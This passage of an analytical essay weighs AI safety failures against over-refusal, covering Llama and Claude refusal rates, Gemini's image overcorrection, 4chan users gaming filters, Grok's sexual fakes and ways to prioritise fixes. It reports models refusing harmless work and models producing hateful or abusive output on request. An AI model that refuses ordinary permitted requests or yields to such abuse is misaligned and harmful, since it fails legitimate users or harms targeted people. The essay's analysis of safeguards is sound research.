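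Some refusals affected the people the safeguards were meant to protect. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to reply because the answer might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews. Al Hasan and Biswas found weaker protection against abuse of disabled people. Airavata had the worst result for any group, giving unsafe answers to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability.

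Developers who fear accusations of racism more than accusations of prejudice against disabled people would produce roughly this pattern. FitzGerald and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation for the chatbots they tested in 2024, arguing that a product that regularly repeated racist ideas would probably provoke a backlash and lose its maker money. But developers may instead have had more examples of racist abuse to train on. A better test of motive would be whether a company first fixes a mild but embarrassing failure or a serious one that nobody would bother to post.

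Al Hasan and Biswas tested mostly small models from 2023 to early 2025. Newer ones can do much better. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages, and it refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% with the one that its public chatbot uses. The same system prompt reduced harmful answers to harmful requests from 5.3% to 0.5%. (Anthropic graded strictly, so the harmful answers included some that discouraged drug use but gave too much detail.)

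Whether the system prompt is worth adding depends on how many harmful and harmless requests the chatbot receives. If it received a million harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 10,000 harmful ones, the prompt would prevent about 490 harmful answers and cause 3,400 refusals of harmless requests, or seven for each harmful answer prevented. Mildly annoying seven people is justified if it prevents help with a stabbing, but perhaps not if it prevents one more tasteless joke.

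The heaviest over-refusal of 2026 has had little to do with offensive material. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the firm Vals AI. Anthropic found that another of its models, Sonnet 5, refused malicious requests in some hacking tests much more reliably than the previous version, but also over-refused more. Companies' fear of a catastrophe explains these refusals better than concern about screenshots of racist output.

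Companies also get complaints about excessive caution, and sometimes give way to them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less useful for building rival AI models. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but after the launch it agreed to tell users whenever the safeguard took effect. A company can evidently change its policy over very rare cases when the people affected are vocal.

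### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's experience in February 2024 shows that trying to avoid one kind of embarrassment can produce another. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, three weeks after Gemini began making pictures of people. Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted a request for football players to produce pictures of a range of people, because its users live all over the world.

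Google had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people made no sense, so Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some ordinary requests. Many users complained that it would not draw white people. Google then stopped Gemini from making pictures of people while it worked on a better version.

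The original tuning was an overcorrection because it changed pictures that needed no change. Whether the suspension was also an overcorrection is more debatable. It took the feature away even from people who wanted a picture of a footballer, because of failures that mostly concerned history and race. But if Google had only blocked the words "Viking" and "Nazi", it would have ended the worst of the mockery without fixing the cause. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, which at least addressed the cause as well as the mockery.

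Users on /pol/ were posting Gemini's refusals as proof of a Jewish plot, but criticism also came from well beyond the forum. Eastern Mirror (2024) reports that Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and that an Indian minister raised a possible breach of the country's technology laws. Musk runs a competitor, so he had an interest in criticising Google. Still, when a refusal is absurd enough, people can already see that something is wrong with the product, and extremists only have to supply a reason for it.

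A single refusal is weak evidence of bias because it doesn't show how the model would have treated the opposite request. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposing points of view. The company can then measure whether a model helps with one request and refuses the other, and if the model treats both alike, the company can use the results to answer its critics. Those results would not convince believers in Tay's Law, but they might persuade people who have only seen one screenshot of a refusal.

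### Do restrictions provoke people or put them off?

Graphika's Cristina López G. said that members of the 4chan challenge behind the Swift images saw each new restriction as an obstacle to defeat. In Bloomberg's report, she concluded that companies have to understand this game-like behavior to prevent abuse "at the source". If most abusers think this way, tightening a safeguard could be partly self-defeating.

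Later evidence suggests that restrictions provoke some people, but only a minority. The number of images Grok posted publicly fell steeply after xAI restricted it. The restrictions can't explain the whole drop, because the novelty had worn off by then and some of the activity may have moved to the private app. But if restrictions mainly provoked people, the number would more likely have risen. A few users persisted, and a handful of accounts made a disproportionate share of the later fakes.

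Abuse on 4chan's Adult Requests board continued after users moved to open-weight models. The move also left most of them dependent on the few who know how to run the software, which is another obstacle to abuse.

In Anthropic's longer test conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% of them without a system prompt and all of them with one. A language model played the user, following a description of a persona and its tactics. The results show that the system prompt improved the model's answers, but not how it would affect the behaviour of real users, who might get bored and go elsewhere or brag to friends about winning.

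X may already have the data for a better test. If it blocked certain images only in countries where they are illegal, it could compare users on either side of a border before and after the change. If attempts fell among people who had tried once or twice but rose among the most persistent, both López G. and the defenders of restrictions would be right. The company could then design its safeguards to discourage occasional users and close the accounts of the persistent ones.

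### Why trophies still deserve attention

The Grok post with 27 million views is the best reason not to dismiss trophies as stunts. It revealed a weakness that users needed no skill to exploit, and six months later they were exploiting it on a huge scale. If the post had embarrassed xAI into fixing the weakness in June 2025, the company could have spared many women and some children from harm. A screenshot can look the same whether the failure is rare or common, so a safety team has to investigate to find out which it is.

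Hateful chatbot posts can also harm people who never use the product. An antisemitic post may frighten or demoralise Jewish readers even if the model produces one only once in a million replies. It would be wrong to treat such a post only as damage to the company's image.

Apart from conscience, concern for their reputation with advertisers, customers and newspapers may also be the only pressure on developers to prevent hateful but legal output. Persily told The Washington Post that broadly restricting such speech by AI tools would conflict with the US constitution, though developers might be liable for defamation. American regulators can therefore act against sexual fakes but can do very little about a chatbot that praises Hitler.

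Reputational pressure is limited as a form of discipline because it works best on companies that were already anxious to look respectable. Google withdrew a popular feature after it produced historically inaccurate images of Vikings. xAI, whose owner markets Grok partly on its lack of restraint, was much slower to act when people used Grok to undress real women in images.

### Better ways to choose what to fix

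In the second part of their VOX-Pol series, Macdonald and Czerwinsky recommend that developers test models against the habits of each movement and publish the results in system cards and transparency reports. Anthropic partly does this in its system card for Fable 5.1. It reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about violent extremism, and was slightly more willing to play an extremist when a user gave an academic or historical reason. This is useful because it identifies a weakness that could affect many subjects. But Anthropic treats violent extremism as one category, so readers can't tell whether the problem was greater with jihadist, far-right or incel material. Windeler and Rice's test of conversations about radicalisation could help provide that detail.

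FitzGerald and colleagues warn against simply lengthening the list of forbidden topics, since new conspiracy theories appear faster than developers can add them. They would rather train models to recognise the ways people ask leading questions, whatever the subject. That would be harder, but less tied to whichever topic caused the latest scandal.

Macdonald and Czerwinsky also want AI developers and social networks to share warning signs routinely, because a developer can see what someone asked for but usually not where the picture went, and a social network can see the picture spread but not the requests behind it. GIFCT, an industry forum against terrorist content, set up a group for sharing such signals in early 2026. The leading AI developers have their own forum, but it does not specialise in extremism. Macdonald and Czerwinsky would also share signals with outside researchers and people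 who work to prevent violence, who often know about small sites whose owners would never join.

Much existing cooperation depends on hashes, which GIFCT (2025) describes as digital fingerprints of specific pieces of media. Hashes are good at finding copies, and matching them produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child abuse reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026. But a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to match, and Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's filters had this difficulty with AI-edited photographs. Companies facing new AI images will need to share descriptions of tactics and symbols as well as hashes.

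Limits on public posting would address a problem specific to chatbots that post publicly, such as Grok. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" and pointed out that its place inside X allows its outputs to go viral. X could show a reply only to the person who asked for it, who would then have to publish it under their own name. People who collect offensive outputs could no longer get them posted from the company's own account, and abusers could no longer have the chatbot post a fake beneath a woman's photograph. They could still post it themselves, however, and private conversations would be no safer. This measure would reduce a company's embarrassment faster than it reduced harm, so it would not be enough on its own.

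Action against accounts, such as bans, can address a user's behavior across many requests, which suits a problem in which a few users do much of the damage. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half and, by July 2026, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals are of little use for measuring action against extremism, because they include all kinds of breach, even using the service from an unsupported country, and the company gives no breakdown. It publishes much more detail on child abuse, which American law requires companies to report.

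Companies can also ban people by mistake. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a ratio of about 11%, up from about 3% a year earlier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company relies on its own detection systems and on reports from users. Detection matters more for private misuse, because a person who got what they wanted has no reason to report it. Companies cannot ban someone for using an open-weight model on their own computer, because that use doesn't require an account.

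A team with all these options still has to decide what to do first. One way is to estimate the expected harm from each kind of failure:

expected harm = number of cases × severity of each case × share of the harm that the model adds

The last term matters because some harm would happen anyway. If a user could easily have made the same meme by hand, the model has added little. In this invented example, the severity scores are arbitrary points:

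| Failure | Cases a year | Severity | Share added by the model | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive trophy that spreads widely | 5 | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| Sexual fake of a private individual | 2,000 | 50 | 50% | 50,000 |
| Private chat that encourages someone planning violence | 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 |

The trophies rank last by a factor of a hundred, so they would probably stay last even if their severity score were badly wrong. The order of the other two is much less certain. If the chatbot's share of the harm in the violent cases were 60% instead of 10%, those cases would rank first, and nobody knows the real share. The number of cases is also uncertain. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, judged that most uses of AI by terrorists and violent extremists were still exploratory.

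A team could abuse this method by choosing severity scores that justify what it already wanted to do, so it should publish the scores or at least show them to outsiders. It should also score the underlying weakness, not the screenshot. If the weakness behind the five trophies also allows the 2,000 fakes, fixing it is worth 50,100 points.

### Reporting a failure without spreading it

The media scholar Whitney Phillips examined a similar problem in *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a guide for journalists who cover extremists and trolls. Coverage can give such people the audience they wanted, even when it condemns them. One of the tests Phillips proposes is whether a story has already spread beyond the community where it began. If it hasn't, the article may spread it. By that standard, newspapers were right to cover the Swift fakes after tens of millions of views, but would do better not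 to cover a picture that has impressed only thirty people on /pol/.

Researchers face the same choice when they find material that hardly anyone has seen. They can report it privately to the platform or developer, and publish counts and descriptions instead of the pictures.

When a story deserves coverage, the offensive output is often its least useful part. Bloomberg's article on the 4chan challenge explains who was competing, which products they targeted and how the images spread, without printing any of the phrases that got past the filters. Repeating an output word for word has also become riskier since Phillips wrote, because chatbots search the web and can repeat what they find, as Grok 4 did with the "MechaHitler" meme.

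Reporters could also ask about what a screenshot doesn't show: how many attempts the output took, whether a plainly worded request gets the same result, and whether anyone other than the person who posted it is affected. A company that has the logs can answer all three questions, and answering them would serve it better than an apology that merely confirms the poster's trophy is real.

Google's statement about Gemini is a fair model in one respect, because Raghavan explained both causes of the failure without describing any of the offending pictures. But he didn't say how many requests had gone wrong, so readers still had only the screenshots to judge how common the failure was.
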